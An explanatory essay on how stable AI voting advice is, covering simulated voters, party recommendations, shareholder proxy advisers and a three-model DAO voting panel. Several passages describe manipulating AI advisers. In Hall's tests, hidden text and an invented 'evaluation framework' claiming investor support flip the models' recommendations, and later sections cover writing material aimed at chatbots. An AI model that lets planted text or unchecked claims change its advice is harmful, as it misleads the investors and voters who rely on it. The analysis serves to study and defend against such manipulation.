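Accuracy is a poor measure of order consistency. Suppose two models each answer 100 pairs in both orders. The first chooses the same policy in both orders and is right on 70 pairs. The second switches its choice when the order changes on 40 pairs, so it is right once and wrong once on each of them, and it is right both times on 50 of the remaining 60. Both models get 140 of 200 answers right, but whoever decides which policy comes first could determine the second model's vote on 40 of the 100 pairs.

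Asking in both orders also provides a simple safeguard because the system can abstain when the two answers conflict. If order consistency is 70%, it would abstain on 30% of questions.

### Simulating the voters of Aarau

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections. The final version, published in February 2026, includes results collected as late as August 2025. The 363 elections came from applying many combinations of model, ballot form, voter description and counting method to only five sets of human choices: three US presidential elections, a survey in the Swiss town of Aarau, and Aarau's 2023 participatory budgeting vote. In that vote, on how to spend 50,000 francs, 1,703 residents each divided ten points among at least three of 33 projects. The researchers simulated the 505 who had also answered a survey about themselves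 and their preferences.

The simulated ballots matched people's real choices 84.5% of the time in the US elections, 28% in the five-project survey and under 6% in the 33-project vote. These figures measure how well a model reproduces a particular person's vote, not whether it votes the same way twice. They also aren't directly comparable, because a random guess is right half the time with two presidential candidates but rarely with 33 projects.

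Majumdar and colleagues also compared each model's ballots across forms. Agreement ranged from about 69% for DeepSeek R1 to 76% for Llama3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini at 74%. Llama3-8B did well partly because it chose from the same few projects for everyone. Agreement for people was 97%, but this comparison is unfair to the models. In the actual vote, residents filled in only a points ballot, and the researchers derived the other forms from it. They took the project with the most points as the single choice and every project with any points as approved, so those ballots were bound to agree. Only the survey asked people to vote separately in each form.

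No ballot form was the most stable in every case. With 33 projects, the approval and points ballots agreed best, by only three or four per cent. With five projects, single-choice ballots agreed best with ballots that scored each project, and approval ballots agreed least with the others.

Majumdar and colleagues also ran a newer test of list order. They sorted the projects by ID number and by cost, each in both directions, and compared the results with those from the town's original order. In most cases the models chose the same projects. The exception was Llama3-8B, which chose two more projects on average with the original order. The study doesn't report how often individual ballots changed.

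This looks like a clear improvement on Zurich, but newer models may be only part of the reason. The Aarau study kept the temperature at or below 0.4 and used prompts that described each voter in detail. A prompt describing someone who cares about sport but not culture gives the model a reason to pick the football pitch wherever it appears on the ballot. The prompts in the Zurich order test apparently told the models only to vote as a university student. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in the Aarau study, also tended to prefer the first of two good answers in Yagubyan's experiment, where the answers were often similar in quality. Order probably still affects a model's choice when there is little other basis for choosing.

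### Two ways to count the same ballots

Majumdar and colleagues' main claim is that the simulated ballots often produced similar winning projects to people's own ballots, even though the individual ballots rarely matched. This was especially true under proportional counting methods, which try to give every group of voters its share of the budget. The best known of these is the method of equal shares, which Aarau used.

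Most cities simply fund the project with the most votes, then the next, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. Equal shares instead divides the budget equally among the voters, who can spend their share only on projects they support. Suppose ten voters have €100,000, or €10,000 each, and four projects to choose from:

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town square | €60,000 | Voters 1–6 | €10,000 |
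| Cycle path | €40,000 | Voters 1–5 | €8,000 |
| Playground | €20,000 | Voters 7–10 | €5,000 |
| Garden | €12,000 | Voters 7–9 | €4,000 |

Counting by most votes funds the town square and the cycle path, which use up the whole budget. Voters 7 to 10 get nothing.

In its simplest version, equal shares starts with the project that costs each supporter least, which is the garden. Voters 7, 8 and 9 pay €4,000 each for it and have €6,000 each left. The playground comes next, and its four supporters pay €5,000 each. Then voters 1 to 5 pay €8,000 each for the cycle path and have €2,000 each left. The town square's supporters can't afford it, because voter 6 has €10,000 and the other five have €2,000 each, a total of only €20,000. The count stops with three projects funded and €28,000 unspent. Cities use various methods to spend what is left, but here it is too little for the square.

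The most popular project has lost to cheaper ones in practice. According to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024), the method of equal shares funded 17 projects in Aarau, while counting by most votes would have funded seven. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) finds that equal shares also selected more and smaller projects in 35 budgets, and notes that the method is harder to explain to voters.

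### Whether proportional counting resists bad ballots

When Majumdar and colleagues replaced people's ballots with simulated ones, the winners under proportional methods matched the real winners about 70% of the time by their measure, which was 31.6% higher than when the projects with the most votes won. Part of this gap arises because the proportional methods pick more winners. Two random lists of 17 projects from the same 33 share about half their projects, while two random lists of seven share about a fifth. To correct for this, the researchers repeated the comparison with only the most popular equal-shares winners, so that both methods had the same number, and the advantage fell to 22.8%.

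The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to how little support cheap projects need. Each voter in Aarau controlled an equal share of 50,000 francs, so 1% of voters could pay for the cheapest project, which cost 500 francs. The most expensive cost 25,000 francs and needed at least half of all voters. Cheap projects can therefore win with almost any set of ballots. When Majumdar and colleagues removed 80% of the voters at random, about 83% of the winners under equal shares stayed the same. The models' mistakes change the result little, largely because it doesn't depend much on any particular ballot.

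Experiments with human votes have given conflicting results on how stable equal shares is. Fairstein and colleagues ran four elections with 10 or 20 projects and gave each ballot form to a different group of people. Under equal shares, almost the same projects won with every ballot form, and counting only a quarter to a half of the voters rarely changed the result. When the projects with the most votes won instead, the result depended much more on the ballot form and on which voters were counted.

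Boehmer and colleagues found the opposite when they added random errors to the ballots of 460 real elections. They redrew a percentage of each voter's approvals at random and looked for the lowest percentage at which the result changed more often than not. Redrawing 25% or less was enough in 187 elections under equal shares, but in only 77 when projects were chosen by most votes. Redrawing 5% or less was enough in 75 elections under equal shares and 17 by most votes.

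These findings conflict less than they first appear to. Boehmer and colleagues counted any change in the list of winners, even a single small project, and a longer list has more projects that could change. Under equal shares, one extra approval can also change who pays for a project, and therefore what those voters can afford next. Most individual winners were safe under every method, and on average over 95% of them kept their funding even when the researchers redrew a quarter of the approvals. So equal shares tends to keep most of its winners but is more likely to lose or gain one or two.

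### When all the simulated voters lean the same way

Boehmer and colleagues drew errors separately for each voter, and Fairstein and colleagues left voters out at random. Language models can also make the same mistake on every ballot, which is harder to deal with than random error. In Zurich, GPT-4 Turbo without personas gave the free bike repair workshops more than five times as many votes as the students did.

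Suppose voters 7 to 10 in the example stay at home and a model votes for them. The model is biased towards cycling, so it ticks only the cycle path on all four ballots. The cycle path now has nine supporters and the town square still has six. Counting by most votes funds the same two projects as before. Under equal shares, the cycle path wins, but the playground and the garden have no supporters left, so the remaining €60,000 can go to the square. Equal shares therefore no longer funds two of its three original winners, which were the two projects the absent voters wanted.

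The numbers in this example were chosen to show that the claim can fail, and other numbers would favour equal shares. Equal shares does protect voters in one way, by limiting how much money a biased group of ballots can control. If a model votes on behalf of 60 out of 100 people and backs the same projects every time, those projects can take the entire budget if the city funds the projects with the most votes. Under equal shares, the 60 ballots control 60% of the money, and the 40 people who voted for themselves can still spend the rest, unless the city's method for using up leftover money gives some of it to the model's favourites. This doesn't protect the people whom the model represents badly, so it protects nobody if the model votes for everyone.

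The Aarau results don't show how large this problem is in practice. The simulated voters in each election shared a model, so some of their errors were probably in the same direction, but the published figures don't separate these from errors that cancelled out. A direct test would be to add the same bias to many ballots in real elections, such as the 460 that Boehmer and colleagues used, and compare the two counting methods.

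List order is one source of error shared across ballots that an organiser can control. Majumdar and colleagues used the town's original order in every prompt, so any bias towards certain positions in the list would have helped the same projects on every ballot. Shuffling the list separately for each simulated voter would spread that advantage across all the projects, and most of it would cancel out over hundreds of ballots, although no single ballot would become more reliable.

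## Party recommendations: individual advice changes while totals stay the same

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could do the job of a voting-advice application, a website that compares a user's opinions with the parties' positions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash advised 6,022 German voters twice on which party to support. It recommended the same party both times to 85% of them, while each party's share of the recommendations stayed almost the same.

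The voters had answered a survey after the 2025 federal election, placing themselves on 11-point scales for taxes and social services, immigration, and climate and economic growth, and rating the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza uploaded these answers in tables of 20 people. The prompt told Gemini to imagine that each person was asking for guidance and to write down which party should get their party vote, which Germans cast alongside a vote for a local candidate.

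### The expert benchmark

The researchers compared Gemini's advice with a formula that resembles the one behind the Wahl-O-Mat, a widely used German voting-advice site. They took the positions of seven parties from the 2024 Chapel Hill survey, in which country experts place parties on policy scales. For each voter and party, the formula calculates

distance = sum over the three issues of (importance × gap between voter and party)

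and recommends the party with the smallest distance. Here is an invented voter with two invented parties:

| Issue | Voter's position | Importance | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 7 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Immigration | 9 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Climate and growth | 7 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

Party A's distance is 3 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 11, and Party B's is 3 × 0 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 11, so the voter is equally close to both. But if Party B stood at 11 on immigration rather than 10, its distance would be 16, and the voter would be clearly closer to Party A. The formula uses fixed positions, so it gives the same voter the same answer every time. Gemini had to estimate the parties' positions itself, and a slightly different estimate in another run could change its advice to a voter like this one.

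Gemini chose the same party as the formula for 68% of voters. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of all voters, while the formula recommended it to about 20%, and 15% said they had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP.

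Following Gemini's advice would still have moved just over half of the voters to a party closer to their stated views than the one they had chosen, and about 12% to a party further away. The benefit was largest for people with little interest in politics or little formal education.

### One voter in seven

Atkinson and Saproza ran the second round to check that their results weren't due to chance, and they found "no cause for concern with regards to reliability of the findings". That is right for their claim about bias, because the AfD's share was almost the same in both rounds, so Gemini's advice does tilt towards the party under this prompt. The advice matched the formula for 67% of voters in the second round, about as often as in the first.

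About 900 people (15%) received different advice, but the totals stayed the same because switches in opposite directions cancelled out. A polling company could ignore these switches, but they matter to a voter who asks a chatbot once and follows the answer. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans turn to AI for election information and that chatbots recommend candidates to them.

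How much the switches matter depends on which voters they affected. If Gemini changed its mind only about people who were almost equally close to two parties, as in the table, either answer was reasonable and the mistake was presenting one as the best match. If it moved people to a party much further from their views, it gave them bad advice at least once. Atkinson and Saproza could use their existing data to calculate how much further or closer the recommended party was after each switch, but they don't report this. Even a voter who is equally close to the CDU/CSU and the AfD on all three scales (taxes, immigration and climate) may have strong reasons, which the survey didn't ask about, to vote for one and never for the other.

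Consistent disagreement with the formula was at least as common as changing advice. A voter whose recommendation changed can have received the formula's choice at most once. Given match rates of 68% and 67%, between 60% and 67% of voters therefore received the formula's choice both times, and between 18% and 25% received the same party both times but not the formula's choice. Some of that second group may have had good advice, since the formula is only one way to match voters with parties. But if the advice was wrong, getting the same answer again would have made it look more trustworthy.

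The Dutch data protection authority also found a strong tilt. Before the Netherlands' election in October 2025, it gave four chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Euronews, 2025). Over 56% of the advice was to vote for one of two parties, the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Every party had the same number of profiles, so the popularity of those two parties can't explain the result.

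The 15% may also differ from what a person using Gemini at home would experience. Gemini filled in 20 voters at a time, and its answer for each voter became part of the text from which it produced the next, so one changed answer could have led to others. Real users describe their views in their own words, often in the middle of a longer conversation, and wording can change answers too. The advice may also have been steadier in the study if the uploaded tables included the party each person had voted for. The paper's description of the tables includes that vote, but elsewhere the paper says that Gemini saw only preferences and priorities.

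### Five predictions for each American voter

Two runs per person are too few to distinguish a voter whose advice changes half the time from one whose advice rarely changes. Qi and colleagues used five. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B profiles of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and asked which presidential candidate each person would vote for. The profiles included race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not party. These models were predicting how someone would vote, whereas Gemini was recommending how someone should vote.

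The researchers calculated a consistency rate for each voter. With two candidates and five runs, this rate can only be 100%, 80% or 60%. Across the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections, Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%.

These figures can be converted into a flip rate like Gemini's. When the five runs weren't unanimous, either 40% or 60% of the pairs of runs disagreed. Two runs of Llama would therefore disagree for between 4% and 10% of voters, and two runs of Claude for less than 0.5%. Gemini's 15% is higher, but that doesn't show that Gemini is the least steady of the three, because its task was harder. It chose among seven parties based on three issues, while Claude and Llama chose between two candidates and knew whether the voter was liberal or conservative.

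Claude was right about 82% to 85% of the voters, so nearly all of its mistakes were the same in every run. It put the Democratic share among men 8.5 to 10.6 points too low and the share among women 3.3 to 8.6 points too high. Because these errors partly offset each other, its overall Democratic share was never off by more than 3.1 points. When the researchers told Claude only a voter's gender, it gave the same answer for that gender all 20 times, so a test that only compared repeat runs would have found perfect consistency and missed the stereotype.

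Qi and colleagues then took the majority of each voter's five predictions, which hides whether the predictions split five to zero or three to two. They show how this can make a moderately divided group look unanimous. If every voter in a group is predicted to vote Democratic in 60% of runs, averaging the runs gives the group a Democratic share of 60%, but taking each voter's majority gives 100%.

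In the actual data, few voters were this close to an even split, and using averages instead of majorities changed no group's Democratic share by more than about 1.5 points. An advice service might see more such voters, since people torn between two parties have the most reason to ask. It could show them how the runs split instead of recommending a single party.

### The same party all week in Japan

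Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the week before Japan's general election on 8 February 2026. They invented 1,100 voters, each with a gender, a region and an urban or rural home. All but a small control group also had an opinion on one issue, which they called the most important. Every day, the models had to search the web and choose one of 11 parties for each voter.

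*AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (Hall, 2026) reports that language models recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which holds roughly 0.9% of lower house seats, to voters with left-leaning opinions. Depending on the model, they recommended it 37 to 98 percentage points more often to voters who opposed changing the country's pacifist constitution than to voters who gave no opinion. The Social Democrats and Reiwa Shinsengumi took equally left-wing positions on the constitution, so policy alone can't explain why the models recommended the Communists instead.

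Each party's share of the recommendations was broadly stable over the seven days. For some models, the advice to individual voters must have been stable too. Grok 4.1 Fast, when it could search the social network X as well as the web, recommended the Communists to about 98% of the voters who opposed changing the constitution, so its advice to any of them can rarely have changed from day to day. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended the Communists to about 39% of the same voters, but these could have been different people each day. The models advised every invented voter daily and the data are public, so other researchers could work out how often each voter's recommended party changed.

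Miyazaki and Hall trace the preference to the sources available to the models. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper, *Akahata*, on an open website, while major Japanese news organisations restrict the programs that collect text for AI systems. The party's site was among the most cited sources for several models. For GPT-5 Mini, party websites, mainly the Communists', were the leading type of source in 42% of answers. In a separate test, models sometimes classified parties' own pages as news media.

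The paper's other results suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. Grok 4.1 Fast without X drew mostly on national newspapers but still steered voters to the Communists as strongly as almost any other model. When Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment in March with web search switched off, the preference became much weaker in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini but didn't weaken in GPT-4o Mini or Grok 4.1 Fast. It was about equally strong with and without search in two larger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models whose preference didn't depend on search may have learned it in training, perhaps from the same open website. List order could also have contributed, because the prompt always named the Communists before Reiwa and the Social Democrats. Shuffling the parties would have tested this.

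The advice to voters who gave no opinion is better evidence that current web pages influence the model. During election week, GPT-5 Mini recommended the Communists to 7% of these voters. In March, with search on, it must have recommended them to at least 25%, because voters with right-leaning opinions were 25 percentage points less likely to get that recommendation than voters with none. With search off, this gap almost disappeared. The prompts were the same as in February, but the March control group had only 44 voters.

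Seven days of steady answers would not have been enough to predict that change, because a model that searches the web can be consistent for as long as it keeps finding similar pages. Parties have an interest in influencing what it finds, and Hall expects them to start writing policy pages for AI systems, much as campaigns learned to write for search engines. Hall also suggests that election commissions or non-partisan groups publish all parties' positions in a standard format that models can use. A fixed set of documents would also make testing easier. If a tester saves the pages a model retrieved and resubmits them with the same question, any change in the advice is run-to-run variation. If the advice changes only with newly retrieved pages, the tester can look at what the new pages contain.

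## Shareholder proposals rewritten to change the vote

Shareholders who make proposals to a company have the same incentive as political parties to write for the AI systems that will read their text. In the United States, a shareholder can propose, for example, that a company report on its carbon emissions, and the other shareholders can vote on the proposal at the annual meeting. Few shareholders attend, so most vote by proxy, which means they authorise someone else to cast their vote. People who own shares through an investment fund usually leave the decision to the fund's asset manager.

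Large asset managers each vote at thousands of meetings a year, and many buy recommendations from firms called proxy advisers. Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the Japanese study, writes in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* that two of these firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have over 90% of the market and that an ISS recommendation may swing a vote by 20 percentage points. Critics accuse both firms of political bias. *Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) points out that both also sell consulting to the companies whose ballots they assess. AI appeals to asset managers because it could read every proposal cheaply and apply each manager's own principles.

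### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ and the regulator's response

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business replaced proxy advisers with an internal AI system, Proxy IQ, for votes at US companies. The system analyses data from more than 3,000 meetings a year and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform, “Proxy IQ”* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The bank announced the change in an internal memo, and Hall notes that the bank has given few details about how the system will work.

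Accounts differ on how much the AI decides. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* describes the AI as a source of data that portfolio managers use to guide their votes. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties with ISS and Glass Lewis*, writes that JPMorgan will rely on AI tools to research companies and make voting decisions. If a person reviews each recommendation, they may catch a flip before it reaches the ballot. Estimates of JPMorgan's managed assets range from about $4 trillion in the Paul, Weiss account to over $7 trillion in Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*. The change covers only votes at US companies, so the shares involved must be worth less than the total.

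Brian Daly, who directs the investment management division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), encouraged this use of AI in a speech on 8 January 2026, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*. Giving a personal view, Daly described an AI agent that could assess hundreds of ballots against a manager's values at almost no cost. Daly added that people would still need to train such agents and review their output, and that managers would have to consider transparency, auditability and their duties to clients.

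The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (December 2026) allows managers and clients to agree that the manager won't vote at all. Under the guidance, a manager that does vote should investigate enough to ensure that it isn't relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. SEC chair Paul Atkins said that month that managers remain responsible for their votes even when they use a proxy adviser, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). Presumably the same is true when they use a language model.

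AI could also vote on behalf of the people who own the funds. Some managers already let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, and 507,000 people were using Vanguard's programme in July 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier, as Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose a model that learns each investor's preferences and estimates the probability that they would support a proposal. The fund would then calculate

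estimated support = sum over all investors of (investor's share of the fund × probability of support)

They leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or no before estimating support. Rounding can exaggerate differences, as can taking each voter's majority in the American study. If a rewording lowers every investor's probability of voting yes from 52% to 48%, estimated support falls by four percentage points without rounding, but from 100% to zero with it.

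### Hall's two AI advisers

Hall built a personal delegate on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked with Claude to write down Hall's views on corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and a dislike of proposals that put ideology before evidence. Hall deliberately chose a difficult proposal, which asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, on the grounds that it presented a contested political question as a human rights matter. Hall agreed with that reasoning, although someone who values transparency could also have voted yes. Hidden text added to the proposal changed the delegate's recommendation to yes.

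Hall also built an adviser to imitate ISS. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions based on ISS's principles of accountable boards, shareholder rights, executive pay in line with performance, and transparency about environmental and social risks. On 35 real shareholder proposals from recent years, it agreed with ISS more than 90% of the time.

That figure may be too optimistic. Hall got it "with the right prompt", and a prompt adjusted to fit 35 proposals may do worse on others. The model's training data may also have included reports of ISS's recommendations.

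Small changes to the instructions, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", noticeably shifted the agreement rate. Hall doesn't say by how much, but with 35 proposals a single changed vote moves the rate by almost three points. Different votes can also produce the same rate. Two sets of instructions could each match ISS on 32 proposals and still disagree with each other on six.

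Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. Shareholder value and stakeholder accountability are different goals, and a proposal to raise wages at the expense of dividends could serve one and not the other. An adviser that always voted the same way under both would be ignoring its instructions. Hall concludes that an asset manager can't escape ideology by delegating to AI, because someone still has to choose the principles and put them into words. *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (Fortune, 2026) makes a similar point and adds that these choices are less visible than a proxy adviser's published policy.

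### The Disney proposal

Hall next tried rewriting the proposals. A variety of new framings easily swayed the model when it didn't have the ISS instructions. It was much harder to sway with the instructions, but Hall did get it to change one recommendation.

The proposal asked Disney to prepare a quantitative report on its diversity, equity and inclusion efforts. ISS had opposed it. Hall's adviser opposed it too, because it went beyond governance oversight into "operational management territory". Hall then added an "evaluation framework" section, telling the model that the subject was a priority for institutional investors and that major asset managers had publicly supported these ideas. The adviser switched to supporting the proposal.

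The added section did not change what Disney would have to do. It also did not address the adviser's objection, because the number of investors who support a request does not affect whether it interferes with the running of a company.

This case shows that an invented claim of support can accompany a reversal, but not how often that happens or whether the claim caused it. Hall doesn't report how often the vote flipped, how many rewrites were tried or what happened when the original text was submitted again. If the adviser opposed the Disney proposal in 90% of runs, ten rewrites that had no effect would still produce at least one yes vote about 65% of the time. The experiment is also the work of one author, and Anthropic has since released successors to the models tested. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which competes with Anthropic, and from a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain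 companies.

Hall also concedes that the attack may be unrealistic, because shareholder proposals follow a regular format and an "evaluation framework" would look out of place. That format may not last. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to scrap the federal rule on which shareholder proposals a company must include in its own voting materials. Without the rule, shareholders may be more likely to send out their own materials, according to Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*. They might then have more freedom in how they present their case.

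### Which changes should move a vote

A rewrite can change a proposal's emphasis, its claims about who supports it, or what the company must do. Hall's "evaluation framework" changed the claims about support and added guidance for the model on how to judge the proposal, which should come from the adviser's instructions.

A change of emphasis alone shouldn't change a vote. Suppose the Disney proposal gives two reasons for the report, the risk of lawsuits and the effect on staff morale. A voter who has weighed both should reach the same decision whichever comes first. But if the rewrite drops one reason or adds a third, it has changed the argument, and a different vote may be legitimate.

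A vote should be able to change when an edit changes what the company must do, even if the edit is only a few words long. Asking Disney to publish data it already collects is a much smaller demand than asking it to start collecting them. The adviser had objected that the proposal interfered with operations, so narrowing the request would have been a fair way to win its support.

Claims about support are harder to judge. Investors' support can be evidence for a proposal if the claim is true, but the person making the claim wants the proposal to pass. The claim must also be relevant to the client's criteria, and none of the principles in Hall's instructions was about popularity. A careful human analyst would check the claim against the investors' voting records or set it aside. A manager that based its vote on an unchecked claim would also struggle to show that it had met the SEC's standard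 on inaccurate information.

Companies usually print the board's argument against a proposal alongside it, so a board could point out a false claim. Hall doesn't say whether the adviser saw Disney's reply. Proposals in blockchain organisations also often contain cues about how to vote. Language models detected such cues in roughly a quarter to a half of cases in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026).

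### Larger tests in 2026

Most of the larger studies test whether AI gives good voting advice, not whether it gives the same advice twice. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026), for example, finds that stock returns were significantly higher after votes that matched its model's recommendations, but not after votes that matched Glass Lewis's.

Lee and Souther gave Meta's Llama model shareholder proposals from US companies, along with the sponsor's supporting statement and the board's reply. The model matched ISS's recommendation on 71.7% of proposals with these texts alone, and on 75% when it also received ISS's published guidelines. Agreement was lowest where the guidelines call for a case-by-case decision. Case-by-case guidelines made up less than 15% of the total in earlier years and nearly 45% in 2021. They leave more to judgement, so wording may also matter more for these proposals.

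As with Hall's adviser, the agreement rate doesn't show how stable the recommendations are. Lee and Souther describe their model as following the guidelines "deterministically", but its recommendation could still change if a proposal were reworded.

For *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (Estin, Capuano and Fallati, 2026), the communications firm Kekst CNC asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity how to vote in board elections from 2023 to 2025 in which an activist investor tried to replace some of the company's directors. There were nearly 50 of these contests, according to *Proxy Voting* (2026). The firm submitted identical queries at different times and from different places, and "votes within a single LLM changed at least once" in 38% of contests.

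The 38% figure isn't directly comparable to the flip rates in earlier sections. The more often a tester repeats a question, the more likely the answer is to change at least once, and the report doesn't say how many times each contest was repeated. If the 38% counts contests in which any of the four chatbots changed its vote, the average chatbot could have done so in as few as 9.5% of contests. A move from full to partial support for the activist may also count as a change. The chatbots searched the web, so some changes may have occurred because they found different documents.

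Support for the company also varied by chatbot. Gemini sided with the company in 23% of cases and Perplexity in 41%. The companies won 59% of the actual contests.

The chatbots also cited support from others in real contests. When they sided with the company, they cited proxy advisers' support for its board 71% of the time, more than any other reason. When they sided with the activist, they cited proxy advisers' support 58% of the time, second to poor shareholder returns. Unlike the claims in Hall's rewrite, these recommendations were often real, and ISS and Glass Lewis had analysed the contests. But an asset manager that switches to a chatbot to escape ISS's influence could end up following ISS anyway. The stated reasons don't prove what caused the vote, but a tester could check by removing the proxy advisers' recommendations from a fixed set of documents and seeing whether the vote changes.

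### Writing for the model, and Hall's remedies

Kekst CNC, which works on such contests, already advises companies and activists to tailor their material to each chatbot. Press releases, including copies on automated websites, made up nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited, while major business publications made up only 6%. The chatbots almost never cited the long slide presentations that both sides prepare for proxy advisers and investors. Estin and colleagues suggest studying whether companies and activists should "flood the zone" with more press releases.

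Hall expects proposal writers to go further and test their wording on the major models before submitting it. In one of Hall's scenarios, three AI systems control 80% of proxy votes, and companies and activists study those three systems instead of persuading shareholders. A proposal writer wouldn't necessarily know a manager's private instructions, and Hall's ISS instructions made the adviser harder to sway. But Estin and colleagues expect even custom-built voting systems to rely on the major language models, so wording that works on a public chatbot might also work on those systems.

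The effect on results would depend on how close the vote was. Shareholder proposals received 27.9% support on average in 2026 (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). Many would therefore still fail if one large manager changed its vote.

Hall's main advice to organisations that use AI for voting is to write detailed instructions that focus on what a proposal requires and discount claims about who supports it or whom it will help. Hall also advises them to treat the AI as one adviser among several and not let it vote alone. Hall asks AI companies to improve their defences against manipulation, offer models with a range of political outlooks, and warn users when small changes in wording would reverse a recommendation.

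To give such a warning, a system would have to run each version several times. For the Disney proposal, it could run the text ten times with the claims of investor support and ten times without them. If it recommended yes nine times with the claims and once without them, it could warn the user that the recommendation depends on those claims. The user could then check whether the claims were true and decide whether they should matter.

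## Three models voting on Polkadot's treasury

Hall's advisers recommended votes, but a person still had to cast them. In 2025, a panel of three language models called Cybergov began casting its own votes on Polkadot, a blockchain network. Polkadot is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body whose members vote on spending and rules recorded on a blockchain, usually in proportion to the tokens they hold. Holders of Polkadot's token, DOT, vote in referenda on how to spend a shared treasury. Language models have made proposals easy to write, and voters now face more than they can read. Cybergov's developer, Karim, wanted to find out whether models could also help voters read them.

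### How the panel reaches a vote

In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, Karim proposed giving the same material to three models with different instructions. The model called Balthazar would look at Polkadot's long-term growth and market position, Caspar at the health of the treasury and developer activity, and Melchior at security and decentralisation. The names come from the anime series *Evangelion*, which is also the only reason for having three models.

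Karim's technical account of Cybergov describes the finished system. Every hour, a program checks for new referenda and saves their text. A separate language model answers some simple questions about each proposal to produce a cleaned version, which all three voters read. Each votes aye, nay or abstain and gives a reason. If at least two agree, Cybergov votes the same way. Otherwise it abstains. Software then casts the vote on the blockchain and posts the reasons, and Karim does not intervene at any point.

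The two-of-three rule absorbs some flips. How many depends on how the first vote split:

| First run | Second run | Panel's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Aye, aye, aye | Aye, aye, nay | Stays aye |
| Aye, aye, abstain | Aye, nay, abstain | Changes from aye to abstain |
| Aye, aye, nay | Aye, nay, nay | Changes from aye to nay |

In each row, one model has switched from aye to nay. The switch leaves the panel's decision unchanged if the earlier vote was unanimous but reverses it if that vote was two to one. A count of Cybergov's flips should therefore separate reversals from moves into or out of abstention.

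The rule gives less protection if the models change their votes together. All three read the same cleaned text, so if the cleaning model leaves out the budget on one run and includes it on the next, all three may change their votes. The shared text also weakens Karim's appeal to the jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, is more likely to be right than any one of them.

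The models' roles seem to have changed between the application and the live system. In the application, Melchior's aim was for Polkadot to outlive us all. That is now Caspar's stated aim, and the reasons published with Melchior's votes assess growth and return on spending. A repeat of a vote should use the instructions from that run rather than the ones in the application.

### The delegation

Cybergov's voting power came from the Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot and lends voting power to delegates. yay.oi (2025) reports in the community newsletter *DecentralizedVoices* that the foundation chose seven groups as full delegates and gave each 2 million DOT of voting power. Three individuals and two AI agents, including Cybergov, became light delegates with 200,000 DOT each. Each light delegate also received 5,000 KSM, the token of Polkadot's sister network, Kusama. Full delegates had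 to vote in at least half of all referenda, but light delegates had no minimum. According to Web3 Foundation's *The Future of Decentralized Voices*, light delegates were meant to vote where they had relevant knowledge and skip the rest.

The delegation ran from 1 September 2025 to 15 January 2026, according to Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices*. Subsquare is a website that tracks Polkadot's referenda.

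Cybergov held about 1.3% of the DOT voting power that the foundation gave to the 12 delegates, so it could decide a referendum only if the result was very close. In *Reflections on the DV Program So Far & What's Next!?*, Zendetta of the Web3 Foundation writes that six earlier groups of delegates, with a combined 42 million DOT, changed the result of about 18.9% of referenda. Cybergov had less than half a percent of that amount. Its flips could do little damage at this scale, so the delegation was a low-risk opportunity to measure them.

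### One referendum, three abstentions

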